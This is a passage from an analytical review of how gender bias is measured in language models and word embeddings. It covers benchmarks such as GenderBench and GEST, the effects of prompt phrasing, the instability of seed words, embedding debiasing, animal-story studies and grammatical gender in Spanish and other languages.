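GPT-2 XL reads the whole sentence and produces one probability for "him" and one for "her". Those probabilities are the same whether the researcher is studying "chef", "recipe" or "crafted". The object and action columns differ only because of the separate word embedding. The table therefore describes how word2vec or GloVe represents these words, and it can't show how much "recipe" influenced GPT-2 XL.

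The exponent can also make a word appear more biased merely because the sentence makes both pronouns unlikely. If both pronouns in the example had a probability of 0.1% instead of 10%, the same similarities would give "her" 67% of the total instead of 56%.

Removing the occupation is a more direct test, because it changes what the language model reads, but the result depends on the word that replaces it. With "someone" in place of the occupation, GPT-2 XL's unadjusted male share fell from 51% to 40%. When the paper repeated the test with GPT-J, "someone" lowered the male share from 53% to 41%, while "person" raised it to 65%. Neither word is neutral, so the fall in GPT-2 XL doesn't by itself show that occupations had made "him" more likely.

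A better design would change one word at a time and combine every occupation with every object and action. For example, both the chef and the mechanic would craft a recipe in one sentence and repair an engine in another. Some of the sentences would be odd, but the average over all combinations would show what each word contributes. GenderLexicon can't show this because ChatGPT chose objects that suit the occupations.

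GenderLexicon avoids one source of error because it needs no list of feminine and masculine verbs. The paper's Japanese dataset, however, uses topics labelled by gender, 15 for each, which the researchers took from what they describe as traditional Japanese culture. Many are about family position, such as "breadwinner of the family" and "non-involved fathers" for men and "family over career" for women. "Modest" is on both lists, so a sentence about modesty has no clear stereotypical answer.

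### Traits and temperament

A trait can serve as a probe in the same way as a job. GenderBench's *Inventories* asks for the backstory of a character in a novel who "is affectionate" or "is aggressive", for example, and counts the pronouns in the answer. It uses 149 such descriptions. The main score is

male share for masculine traits − male share for feminine traits

A score of 0 means the type of trait makes no difference on average, and 1 means all characters with masculine traits are men and all those with feminine traits are women.

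Across the 12 models that Pikuliak tested, the trait score ranged from 0.00 to 0.32, while the stereotyping score for characters with jobs ranged from 0.57 to 0.84. Traits look like a much weaker cue than jobs, though part of the gap may come from how the scores are calculated. The job score is a slope over the full range of human ratings, while the trait score compares the averages of two lists that may include many weakly gendered words.

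Suppose people rated the feminine traits as 30% male on average and the masculine ones as 70% male. A model that followed those ratings with a slope of 0.6 would get a trait score of only 0.6 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.24. So some of the difference between jobs and traits may come from the scoring. Rating the 149 descriptions on the scale used for jobs would show how much.

The labels come from psychological inventories published in 1974, 1984 and 2011. For the 1974 inventory, Sandra Bem asked American students how desirable each trait was in a man or in a woman. Their answers are evidence of what they thought society wanted, which may not match what people now expect of the women and men they meet.

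#### GEST

Pikuliak, Hrckova and colleagues (2023), in *Women Are Beautiful, Men Are Leaders*, took more care over the labels. Their dataset, GEST, covers 16 stereotypes, seven about women (such as being emotional, caring or neat) and nine about men (such as being leaders, providers or childish). They developed the list in three steps:

1. The team interviewed five gender experts from universities and non-governmental organisations. A researcher with sociological training then collected more than 100 stereotypes from the literature, which the team merged into 16 and sent back to the experts.
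2. Five professional translators wrote 4,002 sentences to illustrate them. Most are in the first person and reveal no gender in English, such as "I am emotional".
3. Members of the team judged whether each sentence sounded female or male before they knew which stereotype it was meant to illustrate. They removed 323 sentences in this way and 114 more that were not in the first person, which left 3,565.

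The blind judgement in the last step is a useful check, although the judges belonged to the research team and were all under 40. Such labels can vary considerably. Bem's inventory lists "childlike" as a feminine trait, whereas GEST treats being childish as a stereotype about men.

To test an English model, the researchers put each sentence in quotation marks and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the speaker. The stereotype score is

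(average of P(he) / P(she) for stereotypes about men) / (average of P(he) / P(she) for stereotypes about women)

where both averages are geometric means. If "he" is three times as likely as "she" after the male stereotypes and 1.5 times as likely after the female ones, the score is 2. A model that made "he" three times as likely after every sentence would score 1, the unbiased value. A general preference for one pronoun therefore can't pass for a stereotype, which was the difficulty with the test by Belém and colleagues.

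All 33 English models scored above 1. Larger models tended to score higher, and instruction tuning raised the scores further. These models date from 2023 or earlier, and none was tested as a chatbot.

GEST can also test translation, because in Slovak, for example, the adjective in "I am emotional" has to be masculine or feminine. In 31 of 32 combinations of translation system and language, sentences about beauty were the most likely to come out feminine. Sentences about leadership and professionalism were the most masculine overall.

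However, the systems tended to translate the sentences for "men are sexual" with feminine forms. Pikuliak and colleagues suspect that the systems learned this from texts that sexualise women. If so, the experts correctly identified a belief about men, but the sentences that illustrate it also fit a different belief about women. The dataset counts a feminine translation of these sentences as going against the stereotype, even though it may follow another one.

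#### One set of stereotypes, several questions

GenderBench reuses GEST in three ways. It asks models whether they agree with a stereotype, asks whether women or men are more likely to say a sentence, and uses the sentence as the motto of a fictional character. Here are the scores for four models, alongside those for traits and jobs:

| Model | Agrees with stereotypes | Matches sentences to the expected gender | Characters from mottoes | Characters from traits | Characters from jobs |
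|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| Phi-4 | 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.84 |

The columns use different scales, so scores can only be compared within a column. The agreement test also includes stereotypes from another dataset. Even so, the order of the models changes completely from column to column. Gemini has the highest score for matching sentences to a gender and the lowest for all three kinds of character. Llama has the lowest score for matching and the highest for jobs. A model's score on one of these probes does little to predict its score on the others, even when the probes test the same stereotypes.

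### How the user writes

All the probes so far concern the people a model describes. *It's How You Ask* (Van Koevering and Field, 2026) turns to the people who write the prompts, testing whether models reply differently to phrasing that research associates with women.

One study took 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters from a public collection of chatbot conversations and had GPT-4 rewrite each in two styles, one associated with women and the other with men. The first style uses more hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), expressive adjectives ("lovely") and "we", while the second is more direct. Four models then answered both versions of each request.

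For emails and job applications, the women-associated prompts generally produced texts that were easier to read and used shorter words, though not for every model and measure. GPT-4's replies to them were also less formal. According to the paper's abstract, these prompts produced shorter replies, but word count differed significantly only in GPT-4's emails.

To compare phrasing with an explicit cue, the researchers added an instruction to sign off with a common female or male first name. The names had no significant effect on any measure, while the phrasing still did. These are GPT-4's averages, with grade level meaning the US school year in which a typical pupil could read the text:

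| | Women-associated phrasing, female name | Women-associated phrasing, male name | Men-associated phrasing, female name | Men-associated phrasing, male name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails, letters per word | 4.94 | 4.89 | 4.99 | 4.95 |
| Emails, grade level | 9.56 | 9.60 | 9.93 | 9.92 |
| Job applications, letters per word | 5.26 | 5.27 | 5.38 | 5.43 |
| Job applications, grade level | 13.35 | 13.21 | 13.72 | 13.73 |

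Phrasing clearly matters more than names here, but its effect is small. It changes the grade level by less than half a school year, and a slightly plainer email isn't necessarily worse. GPT-4 compared 105 pairs of documents on how competent their authors seemed and rated 67 pairs as ties. It favoured the reply to the men-associated prompt in 25 pairs and the other reply in 11.

The comparison is also uneven, because the rewriting changes the whole prompt and the name changes only a few words at the end. Some rewrites also changed the request. One user asked for help with an email to a professor. In the women-associated version, the user asks for guidance on how to write it, while in the men-associated version the user only states the problem. Human judges thought 57 of 60 rewrites kept the original task, but they rated the women-associated versions as less realistic (3.35 out of 5, against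 4.33 for the men-associated ones).

The instructions to GPT-4 for the women-associated versions also called for more pronouns, including "she" and "her". Some of those prompts may contain gendered markers as a result, which would weaken the contrast between implicit and explicit cues. Researchers could rerun the test without the affected prompts.

The evidence that women write this way is uneven too. The paper cites a large study of formal writing for some of the differences, but it cites two studies of dialogue from the films *Birds of Prey* and *North Country* for its claim that women use tag questions about twice as often as men. Screenwriters wrote those lines, so the studies may have measured a stereotype of women's speech. Tag questions are also rare in real prompts, at 0.66% in the collection the paper used.

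Van Koevering and Field suggest that models may treat phrasing as a proxy for gender. In a small Llama model, a classifier could identify the phrasing style from the model's internal numbers with 98.8% accuracy and the gender of the name with 71.7%, and both were clearest in the same layer. But they also find that the model represents the two largely independently, which counts against the suggestion. The model may respond to hesitant, chatty prompts with plainer text, whoever writes them. That would still put women at a disadvantage if they write such prompts more often and the plainer text serves them less well.

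The gender direction that An and colleagues used for first names could help test whether the model is responding to gender or only to hedged phrasing. If a hedged prompt moved the model's representation of the user towards the female end of that direction, and undoing the shift made the reply more formal, the model would be responding to gender. If the reply stayed the same, the phrasing alone would be the more likely cause.

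## Do results from one list of nouns hold for other words?

The models in GenderBench ranked differently on jobs, traits and mottoes, so a result from one kind of probe may not hold for another. A result from one list of words may also not hold for other words within the same kind of probe. A study of occupations might test 15 job titles or 300, and it usually reports a result about the model as a whole, though English has thousands of job titles and many other nouns for people.

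Results from one list of nouns can be extended to other words in three ways, and a study can support one without supporting the others. If a model's female share is 12 percentage points above the workforce's, averaged over 15 nouns, a reader may conclude that the average would be similar for other nouns. A company choosing between two models wants to know whether the one that looks more biased on this list would also look more biased on another. A developer who has corrected the model's behaviour for the listed nouns hopes that the correction also applies to the rest of the vocabulary.

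### Nouns, not texts, are the sample

For a claim about nouns in general, the sample size is the number of nouns tested. If a model writes 1,000 stories about nurses, researchers can estimate quite precisely how often its nurses are women, but they learn nothing about its librarians.

Take the average of +12 points again, and suppose that the deviations of individual nouns have a standard deviation of 20 points. If the nouns are a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the average over all nouns of that kind is

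12 ± t × 20 / √N

where N is the number of nouns and t is a constant close to 2. With 15 nouns, the interval runs from about 1 to 23 points. With 84 nouns, it runs from about 8 to 16.

Those figures assume that we know each noun's deviation exactly. With n stories per noun, chance differences between stories add uncertainty, so 20 / √N becomes √((20² + 50²/n) / N). The 50 is the largest possible standard deviation between stories about the same noun, in percentage points, when every character is either a woman or a man.

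| Nouns | Stories per noun | Total stories | 95% interval for the average deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 20 | 300 | −1 to 25 |
| 15 | 1,000 | 15,000 | 1 to 23 |
| 84 | 20 | 1,680 | 7 to 17 |
| 84 | 1,000 | 84,000 | 8 to 16 |

Going from 20 to 1,000 stories per noun barely narrows the interval, because more stories can't reduce the differences between nouns. Treating all 15,000 stories in the second row as independent would give an interval of about 11 to 13, which is correct for the average of those 15 nouns but far too narrow for nouns in general.

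Even a precise average may poorly predict the result for a particular job. If the deviations are normally distributed with an average of 12 and a standard deviation of 20, about 27% of nouns lean in the opposite direction from the average.

Fewer nouns are enough to show a general pattern when they all give the same result. In Rozado's study, the 22 models taken together chose women more often in all 70 professions. If those professions were a random sample, we could be 95% confident that at most about 4% of professions would show the opposite preference. This consistency is better evidence of a general pattern than Rozado's overall average, although the professions weren't a random sample.

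Gadhia and colleagues partly allow for the problem in their study of OLMo 3 by treating the 320 narratives from each profile as related rather than independent when they compute confidence intervals. But a profile combines an occupation with a level of education, so a nurse with a degree and a nurse without one count as separate units. Grouping the narratives by occupation would leave only 15 units and probably widen the intervals.

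The base model leaned female for nearly all of the 84 candidate nouns, not just the 15 chosen. Gadhia and colleagues don't report results for the other 69 at later stages, so the increase after post-training could be larger or smaller for those nouns.

#### When researchers pick the nouns by hand

The formula assumes that every noun in the population was equally likely to be chosen. But researchers choose nouns that are common, have a matching labour statistic or seem interesting, and any of these traits can be related to gender.

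In *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar–Postwar Transition*, Sakai, Kwak and colleagues (2025) trained a separate word embedding for each year from 1900 to 1998 and followed 18 occupations, chosen because they occurred in every embedding and had an entry in the national census. The occupations' association with women had a correlation of 0.364 with the proportion of women working in them. The selection rule was necessary for following the same words through the century, but it excludes any job that appeared or disappeared during that time. New jobs have no old stereotype, so the correlation for them might be higher or lower.

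Resampling can't correct for such a selection. A bootstrap, a common way to estimate uncertainty, draws many new lists at random from the original one, with repeats, and recalculates the result each time. This shows how much the result depends on individual nouns. If the original list leaves out "cleaner" and "driver", every new list will too. *Bad Seeds* (Antoniak and Mimno, 2021) makes the same point about permutation tests, which shuffle only the chosen words between groups.

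### The words that define female and male

An embedding score compares occupation nouns with a set of gendered words, often called seed words. Researchers choose both the nouns and the seed words, and replacing "she" and "he" with "woman" and "man" can change the result for the same noun in the same embedding.

In *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020) measured how often this happens. They took 320 professions from Bolukbasi and colleagues' list and scored each one in an embedding trained on Google News, using four measures and one pair of gendered words at a time. The ten pairs included "she" and "he", "mother" and "father", and "gal" and "guy". Two of the measures, the projection and the association score from the second section, are equivalent for a single pair.

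On those two measures, only about a quarter of the professions leaned the same way with all ten pairs. The share was similar on a third measure, a variant of the projection, where "surgeon" leaned male with "she" and "he" but female with "woman" and "man". On the fourth, which counts how many of a word's neighbours lean female or male, fewer than 15% of professions leaned the same way with all ten pairs.

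Agreement across all ten pairs is a demanding standard, since a tiny change in score can switch the lean of a nearly neutral profession. For the projection, agreement between the pairs was 0.45 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. If each pair classified half of the professions as female, that kappa would mean any two pairs agreed on about 73% of them. This agreement is better than the figure of a quarter suggests, but it's still poor for a measure that is supposed to identify the gender lean of individual jobs.

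The size of the scores was unstable too. On each measure, switching to another word pair moved a profession's score by more than a standard deviation, calculated over about 48,000 common words, in about two thirds of cases. Results could also depend on whether the noun was singular or plural. With the pair "she" and "he", "surgeon" scored as male and "surgeons" as female.

In one test, Zhang and colleagues scored 13 pairs of animal names that state the animal's sex, such as "hen" and "rooster", so they knew the right answers. With "woman" and "man" as the reference pair, one measure classified "bull" as female. A measure that can make this error doesn't give strong evidence about occupation nouns such as "surgeon".

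However, many studies combine several pairs, so errors from any one pair have less influence. This objection applies less to the gender direction of An and colleagues, which uses nine pairs, than to a ranking of jobs based on "she" and "he" alone.

#### Lists that contain the stereotype

Adding seed words doesn't help if the words are badly chosen. Antoniak and Mimno collected 178 seed-word lists from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias. Seven of the papers reused lists from earlier work, and the reasons for choosing particular words were often unclear.

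To test whether the choice of list matters, they imagined a scholar asking whether book reviews associate women with unpleasantness more strongly in one genre than in another. They trained embeddings on reviews of romances and on reviews of history and biography, then measured the association using each of six published lists of female words. The lists gave similar results for romances but very different ones for history and biography. The gap between the genres was tiny with some lists and large with others, so the scholar's conclusion would depend on which list they used.

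One of the six lists includes "baker", "counselor", "nanny", "librarians" and "socialite". A researcher who used this list to define "female" and then tested whether "nurse" was female would be measuring how similar "nurse" is to other jobs. A high score could mean that nurses resemble nannies, regardless of what the text implies about women.

How the words are paired can also matter, because the gender direction of Bolukbasi and colleagues depends on the differences between paired words. When Antoniak and Mimno shuffled the gender pairs, so that "she" might be paired with "father", a single direction no longer stood out. For pairs about social class, such as "richest" and "poorest", shuffling instead made one direction more dominant than it was with the original pairs. A dominant direction therefore may not capture the intended concept.

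van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, repeated Antoniak and Mimno's work with new code, because the original code wasn't public, and reproduced most of the results. Antoniak and Mimno had found that a direction captures less of the variation when the two lists are similar in meaning. That result didn't hold in the book reviews, where the replication found almost no such relationship, or a slightly positive one.

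### Would another list rank the models differently?

A comparison between two models can be more reliable than either model's average, because both models face the same nouns. If one model deviates five points more than the other on every noun, it will look more biased on any list. Problems start when the models are skewed on different nouns, as in this invented example, where each figure is the distance of the female share from 50%:

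| Noun | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | 45 | 30 |
| secretary | 40 | 30 |
| chemist | 5 | 20 |
| engineer | 10 | 25 |

On a list of "nurse", "secretary" and "chemist", model A has an average distance of 30 points and model B about 27, so A looks worse. If we replace "secretary" with "engineer", A's average falls to 20 and B's to 25, so B looks worse.

Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022), in *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, looked for such reversals in the BiasNLI test. The model has to classify whether one sentence follows from another, such as "The man bought a bagel" from "The doctor bought a bagel". The doctor could be a man or a woman, so the right answer is "neutral", as it is for every pair in the test. A model's score is the percentage of its answers that are neutral.

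The test uses 164 occupation words. Selvam and colleagues drew a random 10% of them, about as many nouns as in the OLMo 3 study, and recalculated the scores of five models. They did this 100 times. With all 164 words, three of the models scored 51%, 45% and 42%. With the 10% lists, the three models' score ranges overlapped considerably. They still overlapped when the lists contained 25% or 50% of the words, although each model's scores varied less as the lists grew.

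Selvam and colleagues treat the overlap as a sign that the ranking could change, but this evidence is indirect. If a draw contains many strongly gendered jobs, all the models may do badly on it, so their scores can change a lot while their order stays the same. Counting how many of the 100 draws reversed each pair of models would show directly whether the ranking changes.

#### Rewording the sentences

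Selvam and colleagues also kept the occupations and changed the sentences around them. They added a clause such as "who just returned from the beach" to Winogender sentences, inserted an adjective or replaced a word with a near-synonym. None of this should affect whom "he" or "she" refers to. The next table shows how often five models changed their answer when the pronoun changed from "he" to "she", so higher figures mean more bias:

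| Version of the sentences | SpanBERT | UnifiedQA small | UnifiedQA base | UnifiedQA large | Longformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.8% | 5.8% | 16.7% | 15.4% | 9.2% |
| Near-synonyms | 7.9% | 7.5% | 17.9% | 15.8% | 12.1% |
| Adjective after the occupation | 4.9% | 5.4% | 15.6% | 25.5% | 9.8% |
| Clause after the other person | 10.3% | 8.0% | 15.0% | 15.8% | 8.8% |

UnifiedQA large looks slightly less biased than UnifiedQA base in the original sentences, but much more biased when an adjective follows the occupation. SpanBERT ties for the best score in the original version but falls behind two other models when the clause is added.

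Some of the smaller changes may be noise. Winogender has only 240 pairs of "he" and "she" sentences, so SpanBERT's 5.8% is 14 pairs, and the near-synonyms raised that to 19. The ten-point jump for UnifiedQA large is less likely to be noise.

In BiasNLI, changing "bought" to "did not buy" in both sentences cut one model's neutral answers from 42% to 13% but raised another's from 51% to 63%. (The paper's text describes both the fall to 13% and the ten-point jump in Winogender as reductions in bias, but by its own definitions both are increases.)

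These models all date from 2022 or earlier, and some of their mistakes reflect weak grammar more than gender. A current chatbot would presumably handle a negation or a sentence about a trip to the beach better. But wording still matters, since near-identical instructions produced different results in the OccuGender study.

### Do corrections reach words that weren't on the list?

The best-known early correction for embeddings came from Bolukbasi and colleagues. If g is the gender direction, scaled to length 1, and v is the list of numbers for a word such as "nurse", the corrected numbers are

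v′ = v − (v · g) g

The method subtracts the part of a word's vector that lies along the gender direction. Afterwards, the projection of "nurse" onto that direction is exactly zero. The same is true of every word that isn't gendered by definition, so by this measure the correction applies across the whole vocabulary.

A toy example with three numbers per word shows what the score misses. Let the gender direction be (1, 0, 0), "nurse" (0.6, 0.8, 0), "midwife" (0.6, 0.768, 0.224) and "carpenter" (−0.6, 0, 0.8). The correction sets each word's first number to zero. These are the cosines before and after:

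| Pair of words | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| nurse and midwife | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| nurse and carpenter | −0.36 | 0 |
| midwife and carpenter | −0.18 | 0.28 |

All three words now have a gender score of zero, but "nurse" is still almost as close to "midwife" as before and still far from "carpenter". Anyone who knew that "midwife" used to have a female score could guess that "nurse" did too.

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed that this happens in real embeddings. They took the 5,000 words with the strongest gender lean before correction, half female and half male. They trained a classifier on the corrected embeddings of 1,000 of these words and used it to predict the original lean of the other 4,000. If the correction had removed the information, the classifier would have been right about half the time.

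The classifier was right for 88.9% of the words after the correction, compared with 98.3% before it. A second method trains an embedding to collect gender information in one number, which can then be deleted. With this method, the classifier was right 96.5% of the time, compared with 98.7% for an ordinary embedding.

The correction worked well for the gendered words it targeted, such as "girl" and "brother", so Gonen and Goldberg used first names such as "Amy" and "Paul", which indicate gender just as clearly, to test for remaining associations. Female names were still closer to words about family and the arts, and male names to words about careers, mathematics and science. The differences were statistically significant for both methods, though one only narrowly (p = 0.047).

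The classifier may be detecting topics. Words about sport leaned male and words about childbirth leaned female, and an embedding must distinguish these topics to be useful. The classifier's success doesn't by itself prove that any program would treat women unfairly. However, Gonen and Goldberg argue that a program for screening résumés could use these similarities to favour men without seeing a gendered word. In the PNAS résumé study, wording alone affected the scores, which supports their argument.

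#### Does a lower score change what a program does?

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether embedding scores predict behaviour. They used two methods to make embeddings less biased or more biased. One removed stereotypical or anti-stereotypical sentences from the training text, and the other moved words closer together or further apart after training. They chose methods that change which words are neighbours, to avoid the weakness Gonen and Goldberg had found.

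Researchers built programs on each embedding and measured the programs' bias. Some programs worked out whom a pronoun refers to in WinoBias sentences, and others detected hate speech in tweets aimed at women or men. If the embedding score were a good guide to a program's bias, programs with higher-scoring embeddings would have shown more bias.

No such relationship held across the experiments. On WinoBias, word2vec embeddings showed a moderate positive correlation, but fastText embeddings showed none. FastText builds a word's numbers partly from those of its fragments, so "childish" shares some with "child", and adjusting one word's numbers can change those of others in ways that are hard to predict. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advise researchers to test applications directly.

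Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, suspected that the embedding scores and WinoBias might have disagreed only because their word lists covered different stereotypes. The embedding scores had compared career words with family words, and mathematics or science words with arts words, while WinoBias compares occupations such as physician and secretary.

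They repeated the experiment with 45 embeddings, this time scoring them on the WinoBias occupations as well. These are the rank correlations between the association score and the bias of the programs:

| Words in the embedding score | Correlation with bias on WinoBias |
|---|---|
| The WinoBias occupations | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Career and family, mathematics and arts, science and arts | −0.22 to 0.11 |

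The same kind of score predicts very well with one list but has no predictive value with the others. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found a similar pattern in language models. A measure of the models' internal bias correlated strongly with their behaviour when both used the same dataset, but it explained only 2.5% of the variation (r² = 0.025) when the internal measure used WinoBias sentences instead.

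The low correlations also mean that a developer who removes the link between men and mathematics can't assume that the link between men and medicine has gone too. Each time, Katô and Miyao altered the embeddings using an expanded version of the word list on which they then scored them. In the second row, they had strengthened and weakened associations for words about careers, family, mathematics, science and the arts, but the programs' bias towards physicians and secretaries didn't change accordingly.

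Matching the words isn't always enough, because the correlations for hate speech were weak even with words taken from the tweets. Katô and Miyao also warn against replacing WinoBias with the embedding score. Even where the score was zero, the programs were about ten points more accurate on sentences that fit the stereotype.

Chatbot developers no longer correct embeddings in this way, and the closest equivalent today is post-training. In the first OLMo, post-training greatly changed the gender of fictional engineers but had much less effect on builders and repairers. Nobody has shown that OLMo's developers targeted particular jobs, so this doesn't test a correction on listed words, but it suggests that changes can spread very unevenly through a vocabulary. A proper test would train a model to write equal numbers of female and male characters for half of a list of occupations, then count the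 women and men in the other half.

### Stories about animals

Every study of unstated gender in chatbot stories so far has been about people at work, and women were mostly over-represented. When the main characters are animals, males are over-represented instead.

In *Neutrality Bites*, six models wrote short stories about a talking animal whose gender the prompt didn't specify. There were seven animals (bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig and rabbit) and four settings, including a farm and a shop. Nield (2026) reports in *'Virtually Absent'* that 513 of the 23,800 stories had a female animal character and 9,673 had a male one. The other 57% called the animal "it" or used no pronoun.

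Two of the models in the animal study also appear in the occupational studies. GPT-4o wrote mostly about women when Chen and colleagues gave it occupations to write about, but none of the six models, including GPT-4o, had female characters in more than 4% of its animal stories. OLMo 3 made its fictional workers women more often than labour statistics would predict, but it wrote about a female animal in only 135 of 4,200 stories. It avoided gender in most of the rest, but where it did choose a gender, male characters outnumbered female ones by more than three to one.

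The studies differ in more than their nouns. Chen and colleagues asked for the character's full name, which nearly always forces a choice between female and male, whereas an animal can be called "the rabbit" throughout a story. The prompts also differ in length and genre. Asking for a nurse in the animal-story prompt, and for a rabbit with a full name in the job prompt, would show how much each difference affects the results.

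Melanie Walsh, the study's senior author, suggests that AI companies may be using neutrality to avoid gender bias in ambiguous cases, and says that in doing so they have "basically erased female animal characters" (University of Washington, 2026). The companies haven't confirmed this, and some of the stories may be neutral simply because English speakers often call an animal "it". But that can't explain why nearly 19 male characters appeared for every female one. A recent analysis of 300 popular children's books, which Nield cites, found only about twice as many male animals as female ones. Researchers could check whether post-training made OLMo 3's animals neutral, because its training stages are published.

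Seven nouns are too few to support some conclusions. All of Mistral's female characters were cats, so without cats its total would have been zero, while Claude wrote some female characters for every animal. The overall finding that female characters are rare depends less on which of the seven animals are included. Assuming equal numbers of stories for each animal, even if all 513 stories with female characters had been about cats, only 15% of the cat stories would have had one. Female characters are therefore rare for each of the seven animals, though this may not be true for hens or cows.

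The direction of a model's gender imbalance can therefore depend on the vocabulary and the genre. Someone who had read only the occupational studies might advise a publisher to watch for too few male characters, but that would be bad advice for a series whose main character is an animal.

### What a general claim would require

To draw conclusions about occupation nouns in general, researchers first need a population of nouns to sample from, such as every title in an official classification. They can then draw nouns at random, perhaps separately from mostly female, mixed and mostly male jobs so that each group is well represented. If they drop a noun because it is ambiguous or has no matching statistic, they should publish the noun and the reason, so that readers can see whether the dropped nouns skew towards one gender.

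The number of nouns should depend on how much nouns differ. A small pilot study can estimate that spread, and the required number is then roughly

(2 × spread / margin of error)²

With a spread of 20 points and a margin of 5, this gives 64 nouns. A margin of 2 points would take 400.

To claim that one model is more biased than another, researchers need an interval for the difference between them, calculated noun by noun on the same list. If the claim is about a correction, they need to test it on nouns that weren't used to design or train it. Either way, they should repeat the test with other gendered words, sentence templates and types of text, and report each result separately, because an average over stories about nurses and stories about rabbits would hide the reversal. If they can't do all this, they can limit the claim to the nouns and prompts they tested.

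A study can test more nouns without generating more narratives. Gadhia and colleagues generated 2,400 narratives without a stated gender from each version of OLMo 3, 160 for each of 15 occupations. If the standard deviation between nouns were 20 points, the average from those narratives would estimate the figure for occupations in general with a margin of error of about 11 points. Generating ten narratives for each of 240 randomly drawn occupations, also 2,400 in total, would reduce the margin to about 3 points.

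## Do results from English nouns hold in other languages?

Even a perfectly random sample of English job titles would support conclusions only about English. Derner, Sansalvador de la Fuente and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Measure Gender Representation Bias*, cite an estimate that 38% of the world's population speaks a language with grammatical gender. Most occupation nouns in those languages show whether the worker is a woman or a man, while some other languages don't mark gender even in their pronouns.

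The first section's example, "The nurse rang her mother", shows the difference:

| Language | Sentence | Words that state the nurse's gender |
|---|---|---|
| English | The nurse rang her mother. | her |
| German | Die Krankenpflegerin rief ihre Mutter an. | die, Krankenpflegerin, ihre |
| Spanish | La enfermera llamó a su madre. | la, enfermera |
| Italian | L'infermiera ha chiamato sua madre. | infermiera |
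| Persian | Parastar be madarash zang zad. | none |
| Basque | Erizainak bere amari deitu zion. | none |

In German, Spanish and Italian, the occupation noun itself marks gender, which is rare in English. Translating an English list of gendered markers can also cause errors. The Italian "sua" looks like the equivalent of "her", but in "sua madre" ("his mother" or "her mother") it agrees with "madre", whether the nurse being described is a man or a woman. A program that counted "sua" as a female marker would classify a male nurse as a woman.

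These differences also affect unstated-gender prompts. An English speaker can ask for a story about a nurse and leave the gender open, but a Spanish speaker normally has to choose between "un enfermero" and "una enfermera". The prompt is easy to write in Persian and Basque, but the answer is harder to score because pronouns in those languages don't mark gender.

### The masculine generic

Spanish speakers traditionally use the masculine plural for mixed groups. "Los profesores" can mean male teachers or a staff of women and men. German, Italian and Czech have similar conventions. A program that counts every masculine form as a reference to men can overstate how many men the writer meant.

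Suppose a text contains 80 masculine and 20 feminine references to people, and 30 of the masculine ones are generics for mixed groups. The ratio depends heavily on what we do with those 30:

| Treatment of the 30 generics | Masculine | Feminine | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as male | 80 | 20 | 4.0 |
| Leave them out | 50 | 20 | 2.5 |
| Count each as half male, half female | 65 | 35 | 1.9 |
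| Rewrite each with both forms ("profesores y profesoras") | 80 | 50 | 1.6 |

The last row describes a change in writing style that many guidelines now recommend. This change brings the ratio much closer to even, although the text is still about the same people.

Derner and colleagues count masculine generics as male because they regard the convention of using them as a cause of women's under-representation. *Gender Representation Bias Analysis in LLM-Generated Czech and Slovenian Texts* (Derner and Batistič, 2025) adds that, in psychological research, native speakers who read masculine generics mostly pictured men. Derner and Batistič accept that this choice may inflate the male count, but they want to measure the gender that readers perceive. That aim is reasonable as long as nobody takes a ratio of 4 to 1 to mean four men for every woman.

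### Separating people from tables

In Spanish, "mesa" (table) is feminine and "coche" (car) is masculine, so a count of all gendered nouns would mostly measure furniture and vehicles. Derner and colleagues have a language model find the words that refer to people. It reads one sentence at a time and follows three steps:

1. Find every noun and pronoun.
2. Decide whether each one refers to a person.
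3. Record its grammatical gender.

In "La enfermera va al hospital", the researchers count "enfermera", a feminine word for a person, but not "hospital", a masculine word for a thing. They also leave out adjectives, which usually repeat the gender of a noun.

They checked five models' answers against their own labels for 100 sentences in Spanish and 100 in Valencian, a closely related language. The best model, GPT-4 Turbo, had an F-score of 90% in Spanish and 84% in Valencian. (An F-score combines the share of the right words that a method finds with the share of the words it picks that are right.) The method also counts "la persona" as feminine, whoever the person is. Such words made up 5.8% of the Spanish data, so not every error inflates the male count.

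The researchers applied the method to four collections of Spanish texts with English translations, taking two samples of 1,000 sentence pairs from each. For the English side they used the word lists from *BOLD*. These are the numbers of male words per female word in the two samples:

| Texts | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| European Parliament debates | 1.39 and 1.46 | 3.98 and 3.94 |
| Web pages (CCAligned) | 1.07 and 1.07 | 4.03 and 4.54 |
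| Global Voices articles | 1.43 and 1.43 | 4.48 and 4.39 |
| News (WMT) | 3.08 and 3.44 | 6.04 and 5.22 |

The gap between the columns comes from the languages and the counting methods, because each English sentence describes the same people as its Spanish partner. For example, "the teachers" adds nothing to the English count, but "los profesores" adds one to the Spanish male total. Derner and colleagues warn against comparing the columns directly, since the same sentences from the web pages look almost balanced in English but four to one male in Spanish.

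The ratio in official Valencian documents was between 2.0 and 2.9. The researchers suggest that such documents may follow more inclusive conventions. If so, double forms like those in the last row of the invented example could account for some of the difference from Spanish.

They also trained three small models a little further on 5,000 invented sentences. The ratio in Llama 3.1 8B's Valencian output rose from 3.2 to 6.6 after training on stories about men only, and the models' ratios came close to 1 after training on stories about women only.

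### When the job title already states the gender

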